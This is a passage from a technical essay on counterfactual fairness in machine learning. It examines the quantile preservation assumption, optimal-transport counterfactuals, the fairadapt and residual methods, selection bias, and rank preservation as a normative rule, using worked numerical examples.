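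The method must therefore turn one sixth of the fails in this group into passes. Since the records don't show which ones, it picks them at random. Without the QPA, any share from one sixth to five sixths would be consistent with the data. Plečko and Meinshausen also considered giving each of these people the average value of 1/6, which may suit predictions of a quantity. The average doesn't help with yes-or-no decisions, because any cut-off treats all of these people alike, making the group's pass rate 40 or 100 percent instead of 50.

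The lottery preserves the population guarantee, since half of each group now has a pass. But the individual guarantee fails even if the QPA is true. Suppose the prediction is the changed value of X. A person with A = 1 who failed has a 1/6 chance of winning the lottery and a 1/6 chance of being someone who would have passed with A = 0. The draw is unrelated to her true rank, so only one in six lottery winners would have passed with A = 0. For a person who failed, the predictions in the two worlds therefore differ with probability 2 × 1/6 × 5/6, or about 28 percent.

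The lottery does not account for differences in ability or luck among people who failed a test. Leaving out luck is arguably reasonable, because luck would differ between the worlds anyway. Generali Lince and colleagues redraw chance events for this reason, such as a distracting neighbour who keeps a student from finishing homework.

No other rule solves the problem. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* that a deterministic, counterfactually fair predictor must treat two records alike whenever they could belong to the same person in different worlds. In the example, someone who failed with A = 1 might have failed or passed with A = 0, and someone who passed with A = 1 would have passed with A = 0. These links connect all four combinations of A and X, so an office that knows nothing else must give everyone the same prediction, or the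 same chance if it uses a lottery. To satisfy counterfactual fairness, the office would have to ignore the test result, though it could still use people's ranks on continuous variables.

With A = 1 as the baseline, one fifth of the people with A = 0 who passed would lose their pass instead. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that people might accept the lottery as a form of positive discrimination when the advantaged group is the baseline. They also have a method that doesn't use a single baseline and spreads the randomness over both groups.

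Coarse records cause part of the problem. If an office keeps the test scores behind its pass/fail results, it can rank everyone without a lottery. But a variable such as marital status has no underlying score.

### Categories with and without an order

With more than two categories, Plečko and Meinshausen reassign people so that the changed group has the same share in each category as the baseline group, and they choose the reassignment with the smallest total penalty. If the categories have an order, the penalty for a move grows with the number of steps, for instance as its square, and the best reassignment then matches ranks. If the categories have no meaningful order, every move has the same penalty, so the method keeps as many people as possible in their original category.

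An invented example with three levels of qualification shows the difference. In the group with A = 1, 50 percent have no qualification, 30 percent have a school certificate and 20 percent have a degree. In the baseline group, the shares are 30, 40 and 30 percent.

| Actual qualification (A = 1) | New value if the order counts | New value if the order is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% none, 40% certificate | 60% none, 20% certificate, 20% degree |
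| Certificate | 67% certificate, 33% degree | 100% certificate |
| Degree | 100% degree | 100% degree |

Both columns give the group the right shares. The first changes the records of 30 percent of the group, by one step each. The second changes only 20 percent, but it gives degrees to some people with no qualification and to nobody with a certificate. When several categories must shrink and several must grow, ignoring the order of the categories can also leave more than one solution that changes the fewest records.

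Plečko and Meinshausen propose ordering categories, such as occupations, by the outcome. A lender could rank occupations by the share of people in the baseline group who repay their loans, then match ranks as before. This assumes that the same order holds in the other group, which the lender can check in its records. But the order depends on the outcome being predicted. A lender and a health insurer might rank occupations differently and so assign the same nurse different counterfactual jobs, although the job she would have had as a man doesn't depend on which outcome they predict.

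Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, avoid choosing an order for the categories. They train a classifier to predict a person's category from her other features, and replace the category with the predicted probabilities. Because these are continuous, the method can map the women's probabilities to the men's. They tried this on the German Credit data, a standard set of loan records. For one woman who borrowed to buy equipment, the classifier gave probabilities of about 11 percent for a car, 79 percent for equipment and 9 percent for other purposes. Her counterfactual probabilities as a man were about 16, 70 and 15 percent, so equipment remained the most likely purpose.

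The method was less accurate for marital status in the Adult data. About 62 percent of the men were married, 27 percent had never married and 12 percent were separated. With a detailed classifier, the women's counterfactual probabilities averaged 67, 25 and 8 percent. Fernandes Machado and colleagues suggest that the normal distributions they assume fit poorly when probabilities are close to zero or one.

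A more basic problem is that the classifier ignores the person's actual category, so two women with the same other features get the same counterfactual probabilities even if one borrowed for a car and the other for equipment. The office must also choose a single category from the probabilities. It can take the most likely one, which may distort the share of people in each category, or draw one at random, which makes the result depend on chance again.

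### Optimal transport

A transport map gives each member of one group a new value so that the new values have the other group's distribution. The optimal transport map is the one that changes the values least on average, usually measured by squared distance.

For a single continuous variable, this is the map that preserves ranks. Suppose two people score 10 and 12, and the scores available in the other group are 13 and 16. Keeping their order gives a total squared change of 3² + 4² = 25, while reversing it gives 6² + 1² = 37. Restoring the order of such a pair always lowers the total, a fact that Plečko and Meinshausen also cite in support of the QPA.

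The agreement ends when there are two variables. Suppose that standardised grades and test scores each follow a standard normal distribution in both groups, but are independent in the group with A = 1 and have a correlation of 0.6 in the group with A = 0. Consider a person with A = 1 whose grade is one standard deviation above the mean and whose test score is average, written (1, 0).

If the method handles grades first, she keeps her grade of 1. Her test score is at the median for people with her grade. Among people with A = 0 and a grade of 1, the median test score is 0.6, so her counterfactual values are (1, 0.6).

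If the method handles test scores first, she keeps her test score of 0. Her grade is one standard deviation above the mean for people in her group with that score. In the other group, grades at that score have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, so her counterfactual values are (0.8, 0).

Optimal transport handles both variables at once. For normal distributions it has an explicit formula, which here uses the square root of the correlation matrix:

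new grade = 0.95 × grade + 0.32 × test score

new test score = 0.32 × grade + 0.95 × test score

| Map | Counterfactual of (1, 0) | Average of her two new values | Mean squared distance over the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades first | (1, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Test scores first | (0.8, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Optimal transport | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.63 | 0.21 |

All three maps reproduce the distribution for A = 0 exactly, so the data cannot be used to choose between them. An office that admits people whose two values average at least 0.5 would admit her under the first and third maps only. Matching ranks on each variable separately would not reproduce that distribution. Each variable on its own has the same distribution in both groups, so this matching would leave everyone's values unchanged and the correlation at zero.

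Unlike conditional ranks, optimal transport also depends on the units. If the office recorded grades on a scale with ten times as many points, differences in grades would dominate the squared distance. Her counterfactual would then be about (1.00, 0.60) in standardised units, nearly the same as when grades come first. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (De Lara and Ganassali, 2025) cites the general result that, as the first variable's weight in the cost grows relative to the second's, optimal transport approaches the map that handles the first variable first. An analyst who uses optimal transport to avoid choosing an order may therefore partly choose one through the units.

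### When transport gives causal counterfactuals

De Lara and colleagues propose using transport when the causal model is unknown. Their transport-based counterfactual model consists of a coupling for each pair of groups. Each coupling must reproduce both groups' distributions and pair the same values in both directions. If the attribute does not change, everyone must keep their values.

Many couplings meet these conditions, including one that pairs people from different groups at random. De Lara and colleagues prefer optimal transport because it changes people's features as little as possible while keeping the results realistic. Using measurements of 260 women and 247 men, they ask what weight and height a man of 80 kg and 190 cm would have had as a woman. Optimal transport gives 59 kg and 177 cm. Matching weight and height separately gave combinations that were not typical of the women in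 the data.

They then prove that optimal transport gives the same answers as a causal model under certain conditions. None of the features may affect A or share a hidden common cause with it. A person's record must determine the noise, and the features must have continuous distributions with finite variances. Finally, the causal map between the worlds must be the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, this means the map never decreases. In several dimensions, it also means that a small change in a person's grade must affect her counterfactual test score as much as an equal change in her test score affects her counterfactual grade.

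Linear models with additive noise meet the last condition because they shift everyone by the same amount. In the admission example, changing sex from female to male adds 6 points to every woman's grade and 8 to her test score, so the woman with a grade of 64 and a test score of 45 would have 70 and 53. With enough data, an analyst could find this shift by optimal transport without knowing which features affect which others.

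The agreement extends to models that also stretch all features by the same factor. In the invented education example, moving from A = 1 to A = 0 doubled the spread of both noise terms. The group means are 12 years and 60 points for A = 1, and 14 years and 68 points for A = 0. Optimal transport doubles each person's distance from the group means, so the person with 13 years of education and a test score of 67 gets 14 + 2 × 1 = 16 years and 68 + 2 × 7 = 82 points. She got the same values when the method preserved her conditional ranks.

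De Lara and colleagues also give a case where the two approaches differ:

X₁ = U₁

X₂ = A · X₁² + U₂

A person with A = 0, X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1 would have had X₂ = 4 + 1 = 5 if A had been 1. The QPA gives this answer if the graph is correct, because a person's rank on X₂ among people with the same X₁ depends only on U₂. Optimal transport gives a different map, because the causal map lacks the symmetry that optimal transport requires. X₁ affects the counterfactual value of X₂, but X₂ does not affect the counterfactual value of X₁.

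De Lara and colleagues compared optimal transport with a linear causal model on real data about law students' college grades and entrance-exam scores, with race as the protected attribute. The two methods gave similar counterparts for typical students. The linear model sometimes predicted grades above the maximum of 4.0, while the transport map was unreliable for students with unusual records.

De Lara and Ganassali show that when the causal graph has no loops and each feature has its own independent noise, optimal transport gives the causal counterfactuals only if each variable's new value depends on that variable's old value alone. The formula for grades and test scores above mixes the two variables, so no causal model of this kind can produce the answer (0.95, 0.32), whichever way the arrow points.

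Another problem arises with three or more groups. In a causal model, a person's noise determines her values in every world, so moving her from the first group to the third gives the same result whether she moves directly or through the second. With optimal transport, the two routes can give different results. Suppose the first group has two independent standard normal variables. In the second group, these variables have a correlation of 0.6. In the third, they are independent again, but the first variable has a standard deviation of 2. A direct move takes (1, 0) to (2, 0), while a move through the second group takes it to about (1.99, −0.11).

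Matching conditional ranks in causal order avoids both problems. De Lara and Ganassali prove that this matching corresponds to some causal model with the assumed graph whenever the graph fits the distributions. The QPA is therefore coherent with the graph, though other choices can be too.

### Transport in causal order

*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* matches conditional ranks in causal order, as fairadapt does, but estimates them differently. If grades affect test scores, it estimates the distribution of scores at a given grade by giving more weight to people with grades near that one.

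A simulation in the paper shows how much the order of the features can affect the result. A person in group 0 has the features (−2, −1) and a predicted probability of 18.2 percent. Her counterfactual prediction in group 1 is 61.4 percent if the first feature affects the second, and 56.3 percent if the second affects the first. Optimal transport on both features together gives 56.5 percent.

Changing one feature at a time also shows how much each change contributes to the difference. Under the first graph, changing only the group label lowers the prediction by 10.7 percentage points. Changing the first feature then raises it by 15.6 points, and changing the second raises it by another 38.2. The breakdown could help an office explain a decision, but each figure depends on the assumed graph and the QPA.

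The paper then compares three methods on the law-school data, using only Black and White students and assuming that college grades affect entrance-exam scores. A logistic regression predicts whether a student's first-year grade is above the median. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability when Black students' records are replaced by their White counterparts.

| Predictor | fairadapt | Optimal transport | Sequential transport |
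|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 0.381 | 0.373 | 0.372 |
| Does not use race | 0.192 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

Any map that reproduces the distribution of White students' features gives the same average, even one that reverses the students' ranking. The similar values across each row therefore do not show that the methods find the same counterpart for each student, and the small differences reflect how well each method estimates that distribution.

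Any ordering of an image's pixels would be arbitrary, because no pixel causes another. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) instead treats the whole image as one variable with many dimensions. For each setting of the image's direct causes, the method uses optimal transport to turn random noise into images. To find a counterfactual, it traces an image back to its noise and turns the same noise into an image under the changed causes.

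They aim to preserve ranks in a generalised sense. For any two people, we multiply the difference between them on each feature in one world by the corresponding difference in the other world, then add up the products. A map between the worlds is monotone if this sum is never negative. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues state that the map is monotone whenever the outcome in each world is monotone in the noise.

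When the outcomes in two worlds are both monotone in the same noise, the map from one world's outcomes to the other's is monotone in one dimension but not always in several. Suppose the outcome is (u₁ − u₂, 2u₂ − u₁) in one world and (u₁, 10u₂) in the other, both monotone in the noise. Two people with noise values (0, 0) and (3, 1) differ by (2, −1) in the first world and by (3, 10) in the second. The inner product of these differences is 2 × 3 − 1 × 10 = −4, which is negative, so the map is not monotone. The counterfactuals also generally depend on the noise distribution the analyst chooses, which the data do not determine.

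## The reasons given for preserving ranks, and the replies

No data can confirm the QPA, so Plečko and Meinshausen give reasons why it is sensible in questions of fairness. The preprint lists five, and the journal version omits one and merges two others. Most of these reasons concern how an institution ought to treat people, although the QPA is a factual claim about what would have happened to a person.

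### The smallest change

For a single continuous variable, matching ranks turns one group's distribution into the other's with the smallest average change in values. Plečko and Meinshausen conclude that the QPA "arises naturally as minimizing the distance between counterfactual worlds".

But a causal effect can be larger than the smallest effect consistent with the data. In the earlier example of managers' ratings, the data are consistent with no change at all, yet changing an employee's sex would move the rating by half the scale on average.

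The argument works better as advice to an office that has to alter people's records and wants to alter them as little as possible. Even then, the answer depends on how the office measures a change. In the earlier example of matching scores of 10 and 12 to scores of 13 and 16, suppose the first two belong to women.

| Cost of changing a score by d points | Total if the women keep their order | Total if they swap |
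|---|---|---|
| d² | 25 | 37 |
| d | 7 | 7 |
| √d | 3.73 | 3.45 |

Squaring the distances treats one large change as worse than several moderate ones, and taking their square root does the opposite. Plečko and Meinshausen restrict the argument to the distance itself and its higher powers, and note that for powers above one, only rank matching minimizes the total. An office that preferred a few large corrections to many moderate ones would have to swap the two women. With several variables, the argument counts against the QPA, because optimal transport can change records less than conditional rank matching does.

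One reason appears only in the preprint. Plečko and Meinshausen consider two groups whose distributions have the same shape and differ only in the mean, and point out that one recovers quantile matching as the difference shrinks to zero. If sex has no effect on anyone's grade, everyone should keep the same grade. But two groups can have equal distributions even though sex affects nearly everyone, as in the managers' ratings. Many other couplings also have the same limit. For example, the correlation between a person's grades in the two worlds could be 1/(1 + d), where d is the difference in means. It equals 1 when d is zero but only 0.14 when men average six points more.

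### Keeping people in order

Under the QPA, two people with equal values for everything that affects a variable keep their order on that variable. Plečko and Meinshausen count this in its favour. It is circular as evidence that people actually keep their order, because it restates what the QPA assumes. Economists have also found that order can change in practice, for instance when children move between small and regular classes.

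Rank preservation has some appeal as a moral claim. If one woman has better grades than another, a correction for the difference between the sexes should arguably not put her behind. This is less convincing if discrimination affects some women more than others. Suppose half the girls in a school have a teacher who takes 12 points off every girl's grade, and the other half have a fair teacher. Anna has the fair teacher and gets 64. Beth has the biased one and gets 60, but would have got 72 as a boy. Matching the ranks of all girls to those of all boys keeps Anna ahead, which preserves part of the injustice. The office can avoid this by recording the teacher and adding an arrow from teacher to grade in the graph. It would then compare Beth only with girls who had the same teacher.

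### Effort and other lasting traits

Only one of the reasons directly supports the factual claim. The noise in a model may represent unmeasured causes rather than pure chance. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that if a woman had been born male, many "genetic, parenting and societal factors" would have been the same. They find the QPA most appealing where the noise measures individual effort and a person's relative effort is unlikely to change.

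This argument is reasonable, but lasting traits alone don't guarantee that ranks are preserved. Parents and teachers may treat a boy differently from a girl, so some of these factors could change. Traits that stay the same can also affect men's and women's grades differently. Suppose a grade is talent plus confidence for women, but twice talent plus confidence for men. A woman with talent 2 and confidence 0 gets 2, and a woman with talent 0 and confidence 3 gets 3. As men they would get 4 and 3, so their order would reverse even with the same traits.

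Luck further weakens the argument from effort. If lasting effort accounts for 70 percent of the variance of the noise in the education example, and luck would differ in the other world, the correlation between the noise in the two worlds is 0.7. The person with 13 years of education would then have had 15.4 years on average instead of exactly 16. The argument therefore supports a positive correlation better than it supports the perfect correlation the QPA requires.

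### Very successful people

The last reason comes from Plečko and Meinshausen, who write that it would be hard to argue that it could be fair for very successful people to have different quantiles in the counterfactual world.

This is a moral argument, and it cannot establish what would have happened. The counterfactual world in the definition of counterfactual fairness is the actual world, with all its discrimination, except that one person's sex is different. That world might well treat a successful person unfairly. A man who owes his position to a network that admits only men would probably have ranked lower among women, and few people would call that unfair to him.

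The argument gives an office a good reason not to turn an outstanding record into a mediocre one. But whether a record is outstanding depends on which other records the office compares it with.

### An applicant who succeeds despite a disability

*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) gives the example of a law-school applicant with a severe disability that, on average, halves the time people can study each day. Someone with this disability who finishes college, takes the entrance exam and does well enough to apply is probably exceptional, and would have done exceptionally well without the disability. But a model fitted to applicants compares her with other disabled applicants, who have all overcome the same obstacle. If she is typical of them, the model predicts that without the disability she would have had the record of a typical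 non-disabled applicant.

To see how large the error can be, suppose that scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and that the mean is 50 for people with the disability and 60 for people without it. If only people who score above 60 apply, then half of the people without the disability apply, but only 16 percent of those with it do.

The median disabled applicant scores 64.1, and the median applicant without the disability scores 66.7. Matching ranks among applicants therefore gives the disabled applicant a counterfactual score of 66.7. Among all people with the disability, however, she is at the 0.92 quantile. Matching ranks among all people gives her 74.1, the score at that quantile among those without the disability.

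| Position among disabled applicants | Actual score | Ranks matched among applicants | Ranks matched in the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Median | 64.1 | 66.7 | 74.1 |
| 0.9 quantile | 71.5 | 76.4 | 81.5 |

If the disability lowers everyone's score by ten points, the last column is correct. Matching ranks among applicants then corrects for about a quarter of the disadvantage at the median and none of it at the bottom. In this example, the QPA holds in the whole population, but the method fails because the office has records only of applicants.

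### What selection does to the noise

In the whole population, the noise (how far a person is above or below their group's mean) has the same distribution with and without the disability. Among applicants the distributions differ, because disabled people apply only if their noise is above 10, while others need only be above zero. The fairadapt method assumes that the noise is independent of A in the data it uses. If the graph contains no causes of A, this implies that the potential outcomes are also independent of A, a condition called ignorability, which randomised trials satisfy by design.

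Fawkes and colleagues prove that a model with independent noise, in which A has no causes, can give the true counterfactuals only if ignorability holds among the people selected. They start from a true model that satisfies it in the whole population, and then derive an equivalent condition on selection. For a person with attribute a and features x, the following two ratios must be equal:

- the chance that she is selected, divided by the share of her own group that is selected
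- the chance that she would have been selected with a′, divided by the share of the other group that is selected

The median disabled applicant is certain to apply in both worlds. The first ratio is therefore 1/0.159 = 6.3 and the second is 1/0.5 = 2, so the condition fails.

An analyst can rely on the condition if the data cover everyone, as in a census, or come from a random sample. Otherwise, the condition holds only if the effects of selection cancel out exactly, and Fawkes and colleagues see no obvious reason why they would in a case such as law-school admission. They add that most men who attended college in the 1950s would probably not have done so had they been born female. Similarly, in the invented example, 68 percent of the applicants without the disability score below 70 and would not have applied if they had had the disability.

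Data can sometimes refute the condition. Because no probability can exceed 1, the condition requires that nobody in the less often selected group has a chance of selection above the ratio of the two groups' selection rates. In the example, this limit is 0.159/0.5 = 0.32, but every disabled person with a score above 60 applies. Fawkes and colleagues calculate a limit of about 0.48 for women in the Adult data. These data include everyone in the source census records who worked any hours and met a few similar rules, such as earning more than $100 a year. A woman who met the rules was therefore certain to be included, so no model of this kind gives the true counterfactuals. Plečko and Meinshausen removed records to make the ages of men and women match, but the women who remained were still only those in paid work.

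Selection also changes how counterfactual fairness relates to demographic parity. A predictor that outputs the true noise is counterfactually fair because it gives each person the same prediction with or without the disability. But it violates parity among applicants, where its median is 14.1 for people with the disability and 6.7 for people without it. A method that matches ranks among applicants achieves parity among them but not counterfactual fairness, and Fawkes and colleagues argue that this parity has no causal meaning.

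They also consider whether 66.7 could be the correct answer to a different causal question. One could restrict the comparison to people who would have applied with or without the disability, but the records do not show who they are. In the example, these people would all score above 70 without the disability, so 66.7 would be wrong for all of them. If the disability instead disappeared at the moment of application, the applicant would already have taken the exam, and her score would still be 64.1.

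### Silva's reply

Silva is puzzled by the example and replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can recognise the disabled applicant's achievement. The modeller can build the disadvantage into the causal model by assuming that nobody would score lower without the disability. The prediction can then be made to increase with both of a person's scores, the one with the disability and the one without it. If two applicants both scored 64.1 and only one is disabled, the disabled applicant would have scored at least 64.1 without the disability, and the other would have scored at most 64.1 with it. The disabled applicant's prediction is therefore at least as high.

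This shows that the definition of counterfactual fairness is not at fault. But Silva's assumption gives only the direction of the disadvantage, and both ways of matching ranks satisfy it. If the prediction is the average of a person's two scores, they give these results:

| Ranks matched among | Applicant with the disability, score 64.1 | Applicant without it, score 64.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants only | 65.4 | 63.2 |
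| The whole population | 69.1 | 59.1 |

The disabled applicant is ahead by about two points in one case and by ten in the other. The office needs either data on people who did not apply or an assumption about how selection works to choose between the two cases. Silva agrees that selection bias is extremely important and recommends the article by Fawkes and colleagues.

Silva also disputes their statement that counterfactual fairness requires every cause of a protected attribute to be protected as well. According to Silva, the definition never required this, although the original article expressed the point confusingly. This dispute matters less for the QPA, because the version of fairadapt in Plečko and Meinshausen's article requires that A have no causes and that the noise be independent. The objection from selection therefore applies to that version whatever the definition of counterfactual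 fairness requires.

### Rank preservation as a rule

In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023) match ranks without claiming to know what a person's record would have been. They start from Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. They define equals by imagining a "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world, in which the protected attribute has no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome. Two loan applicants are equals if they would be equally likely to repay in that world.

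Their main example has an assumed graph in which gender and age affect the amount of credit a person asks for and whether she has small savings. All four variables affect whether she is a good credit risk. For a woman who asks for the amount x, the new amount x′ satisfies

P(amount ≤ x′ | her age, man) = P(amount ≤ x | her age, woman)

The same rule applies to savings. For the outcome, the method takes her rank among women with the same age, amount and savings, and finds the outcome at that rank among men of her age with the new amount and savings. Men keep their actual values.

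With men as the baseline, the QPA leads to the same values, but it implies that the woman would have had them if her sex had been different. Bothmann and colleagues instead leave her sex unchanged and set the amount, savings and outcome directly. They stipulate that these values define a fair world, so no fact about her could make the values false.

They give three reasons for the rule: it guarantees a world in which gender does not affect the outcome, it does not require anyone to imagine an intervention on gender, and it achieves what they call quasi-individual fairness. They consider exact individual fairness unattainable because nobody can identify causal effects on individuals. The first two reasons would apply equally to a rule that reversed every woman's rank. So only the third favours preserving ranks, and it depends on the moral view that a woman's rank among comparable women reflects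 her merit.

The rule also defines more than one fair world, depending on the reference group. Bothmann and colleagues consider men, women or something in between equally valid choices.

### Interventions on sex and race

The second reason responds to critics of causal models of discrimination, which treat discrimination as the effect of changing the race of an otherwise identical person. One of these critics, the legal scholar and philosopher Issa Kohler-Hausmann, calls this model wrong in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019). Most earlier objections concerned whether anyone could manipulate a person's race, for instance at the moment of a police stop.

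Kohler-Hausmann goes further and argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action. Finding a causal effect is therefore not enough to identify discrimination. One also needs an account of the social practices that make up a category such as race, and a moral theory of what is fair given those practices.

Fawkes and colleagues, who work within the causal framework, raise a related difficulty. They are willing to treat sex at birth as roughly random in the whole population, but not race. In the United States, a child's race is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. If these differences are part of what race is, it is unclear what a counterfactual that changes only race would mean. If they are separate from race, the data do not resemble a randomised trial. This is a problem when fairadapt is applied to race,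 as it was with the COMPAS data, because the method treats the difference between the groups as the effect of race.

One response is to consider only how others perceive a person's race, as experiments that vary the names on job applications do. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant definition in causal inference and criticise it. It also would not help defend the QPA, because changing the name on an application cannot change the grades the applicant already has.

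Silva dismisses one version of the objection to manipulation as an "old favorite zombie". According to this version, no aspect of race can be a cause because race has many aspects and no single intervention obviously controls them all.

Bothmann and colleagues only partly avoid the problem of manipulation. Their method never sets a woman's gender to male, but it still needs a graph with arrows from gender to savings and credit, and the FiND world is defined by the absence of gender's causal effects. Anyone who thinks the idea of such effects makes no sense will object to the graph too. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) made a similar point about methods that remove the effects of race along only some paths, since these methods still switch race between white and black on a causal diagram.

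Bothmann and colleagues are closer than Plečko and Meinshausen to Kohler-Hausmann's position on the deeper criticism, because they say openly that a moral judgement defines their fair world. But they do not provide the account of social categories that she asks for.

### Simulations

Bothmann and colleagues calculate the new values with a simpler method than fairadapt's. They fit one model that predicts the average amount for women of each age and another for men. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman of 30 asks for 2,400 and the women's model predicts 2,000. Her residual is 400, and 70 percent of the women have a residual no larger than that. If the residual at the same rank among men is 600 and the men's model predicts 2,500 at her age, her new amount is 3,100. This requires less data than estimating a whole distribution at every age, but it can give wrong ranks if the spread of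 the residuals changes with age. For yes-or-no variables, the method avoids a lottery by changing a numerical score, but the new score can fall anywhere from −1 to 2.

A simulation study based on the credit example compared this method with fairadapt over 1,000 runs, each with 10,000 training records. The study also generated the FiND world by drawing women's values from the men's distributions, so the correct result was known.

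| | Residual method | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a test found the wrong distribution of amounts | 0% | 8.8% |
| Same, for savings | 0.4% | 27.6% |
| Same, for credit risk | 0% | 17.9% |
| Average gap in predictions between men and women (0.112 in the original data) | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| Range of this gap in 95 percent of runs | −0.015 to 0.012 | −0.027 to 0.029 |
| Average correlation with individual ranks in the FiND world | 0.89 | 0.81 |

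Bothmann and colleagues conclude that fairadapt reduces discrimination less than their own method, although its average gap was just as close to zero and only the variation between runs was larger. The comparison also favoured their method because its models had the same mathematical form as the equations that generated the data, while fairadapt had to learn that form with its default settings.

In a second set of simulations, gender also affected age, but the graph given to both methods lacked that arrow. The original gap of 0.172 fell to 0.036 with the residual method and to 0.056 with fairadapt. Using women as the reference group mostly shifted the overall level of the predictions. Individuals' ranks under the two choices of reference group had a correlation of 0.96 for the residual method and 0.98 for fairadapt.

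The simulation uses the same random seed for both worlds, which creates a link between them. The correlations with individual ranks in the FiND world measure how well each method recovers that link, so they are not evidence that real people would keep their ranks.

### The German Credit data

Bothmann and colleagues then applied both methods to the German Credit data, using a graph they chose for illustration. They trained on 800 of the 1,000 records and tested on the other 200. Accuracy for women was 71 percent with the original data, 75 percent with the residual method and 69 percent with fairadapt. If about 31 percent of the test records belonged to women, as in the full data, the residual method's four-point gain amounts to two or three women. The models also predict different outcomes, because each method changes the outcomes as well as the features. Bothmann and colleagues warn against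 using such figures to call one model better than another.

One 22-year-old woman with small savings asked for a loan of 1,567. The residual method raised the amount to 2,095 and moved her out of the small-savings category. Her predicted probability of being a good risk rose from 0.58 to 0.79. Savings changed more than the amount of credit did under both methods.

Bothmann and colleagues list the four women whose predictions rose most under each method and describe them as the individuals who suffer most from discrimination. No woman appears on both lists. The women on the residual method's list are aged 20 to 22, and those on fairadapt's list are aged 24 to 37. The difference is probably due in part to the random draws fairadapt uses for yes-or-no variables such as savings.

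Even if the lists agreed, the description would be too strong. The rise from 0.58 to 0.79 is the difference between the woman's actual prediction and the one the rule assigns her. Saying that discrimination lowered her prediction by 21 percentage points would require knowing how she would have fared without it, which Bothmann and colleagues say nobody can identify.

### Fairness criteria in the fair world

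*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) argues that moving to the FiND world resolves two well-known conflicts. The first is between fairness and accuracy. The second is the impossibility theorem, which states that a predictor cannot in general have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and predictive parity (positive predictions are equally often correct in each group). The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and groups with the same rate of positive outcomes. The FiND world meets the second exception because the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome there.

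They tested this on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, with race as the protected attribute. Lenders approved 67.9 percent of white applicants and 48.6 percent of Black applicants. The table gives the gaps between the two groups in percentage points. The last column is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen approved applicant higher than a randomly chosen rejected one.

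| Data used for training and testing | Predicted approvals | False positives | False negatives | Correct positive predictions | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.1 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 10.9 | 0.716 |
| Changed by fairadapt | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.712 |
| Changed by the residual method | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.713 |

The gaps nearly disappear, and the model ranks applicants about as well as before. But both methods changed the outcomes in the test data too, so these figures measure agreement with approvals in the imagined world. The criteria still conflict for actual approvals. The results are also not evidence for preserving ranks, since reversing every conditional rank among Black applicants would give the same table with enough data.

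Leininger and colleagues say that assuming equal rates is justified if the actual difference comes entirely from past discrimination and biased data collection, but the article includes no calculation to establish this for Wisconsin. They also note that their method needs a correct graph, and that selection bias can make such a graph impossible. *Privilege Scores* (2025) likewise treats fairadapt and the residual method as two ways to approximate a FiND world that nobody can observe.

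### What the rule gives up

An office that adopts rank preservation as a rule can tell a woman which record it used for her, and explain that it chose that record because it belongs to a man of the same age at the same rank. But it cannot tell her that she would have had this record as a man, or how much her sex has disadvantaged her.

The office also loses the individual guarantee of counterfactual fairness. Leininger and colleagues state that the FiND world satisfies counterfactual fairness, which is true within that world because changing someone's sex there affects nothing that matters for the outcome. But a real woman's record comes from the actual world. Her prediction would be the same had she been a man only if the method assigned the same new values to her actual record and to the record she would have had as a man. For continuous variables, this again requires the QPA. Bothmann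 and colleagues more carefully distinguish their aim from counterfactual fairness.

The office no longer depends on a claim it cannot test, but it has to defend the rule on moral grounds. It must explain why rank within a group is a good measure of merit, given that rank also reflects luck and discrimination that affects some members more than others. It must also decide which differences between groups to remove.

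The disabled law-school applicant's new score is 66.7 if the rule ranks her among applicants and 74.1 if it ranks her in the whole population. Under the QPA, at most one of these can be the score she would have had without the disability, but under the rule both define a possible fair world, so the office needs a moral reason to prefer one. Her case was persuasive because she would have done exceptionally well without the disability, and that is a claim about what would have happened to her.

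Silva points out that a student who had to overcome a disadvantage to be admitted will often face the same disadvantage on the course, and that a borrower who meets prejudice in the community is more likely to default. A prediction based on a changed record leaves out this risk, and students or borrowers who fail bear most of the burden. Silva says institutions should share that burden, for example through public or charitable funds for loans, or by making it easy for struggling students to transfer to a course that suits them better.

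## Whether fairness research can do without cross-world claims

An office that adopts rank preservation as a rule avoids cross-world claims. Statisticians were already debating in 2000 whether anyone needs such claims, with medical treatments in mind.

### The debate between Dawid and Pearl

The statistician Philip Dawid argued that researchers can study the effects of a treatment without counterfactuals. No experiment can test how a patient's outcome with the treatment relates to the same patient's outcome without it, so Dawid called assumptions about this relationship metaphysical. As a safeguard, he proposed a principle he called Jeffreys's Law, which says that two models should lead to the same conclusions if no observation can distinguish them. In the education example, this principle would rule out any conclusion that depends on r, the correlation between a person's education in the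 two worlds.

Dawid separates two kinds of question. Someone with a headache who wonders whether aspirin will help is asking about the effects of a cause. Someone whose headache has gone, and who wonders whether the aspirin was responsible, is asking about the cause of an effect. In a reply to Dawid, Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, expresses the questions as two quantities:

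Q₁ = P(headache goes with aspirin) − P(headache goes without it)

Q₂ = P(headache would have stayed without aspirin, given that the person took it and the headache went)

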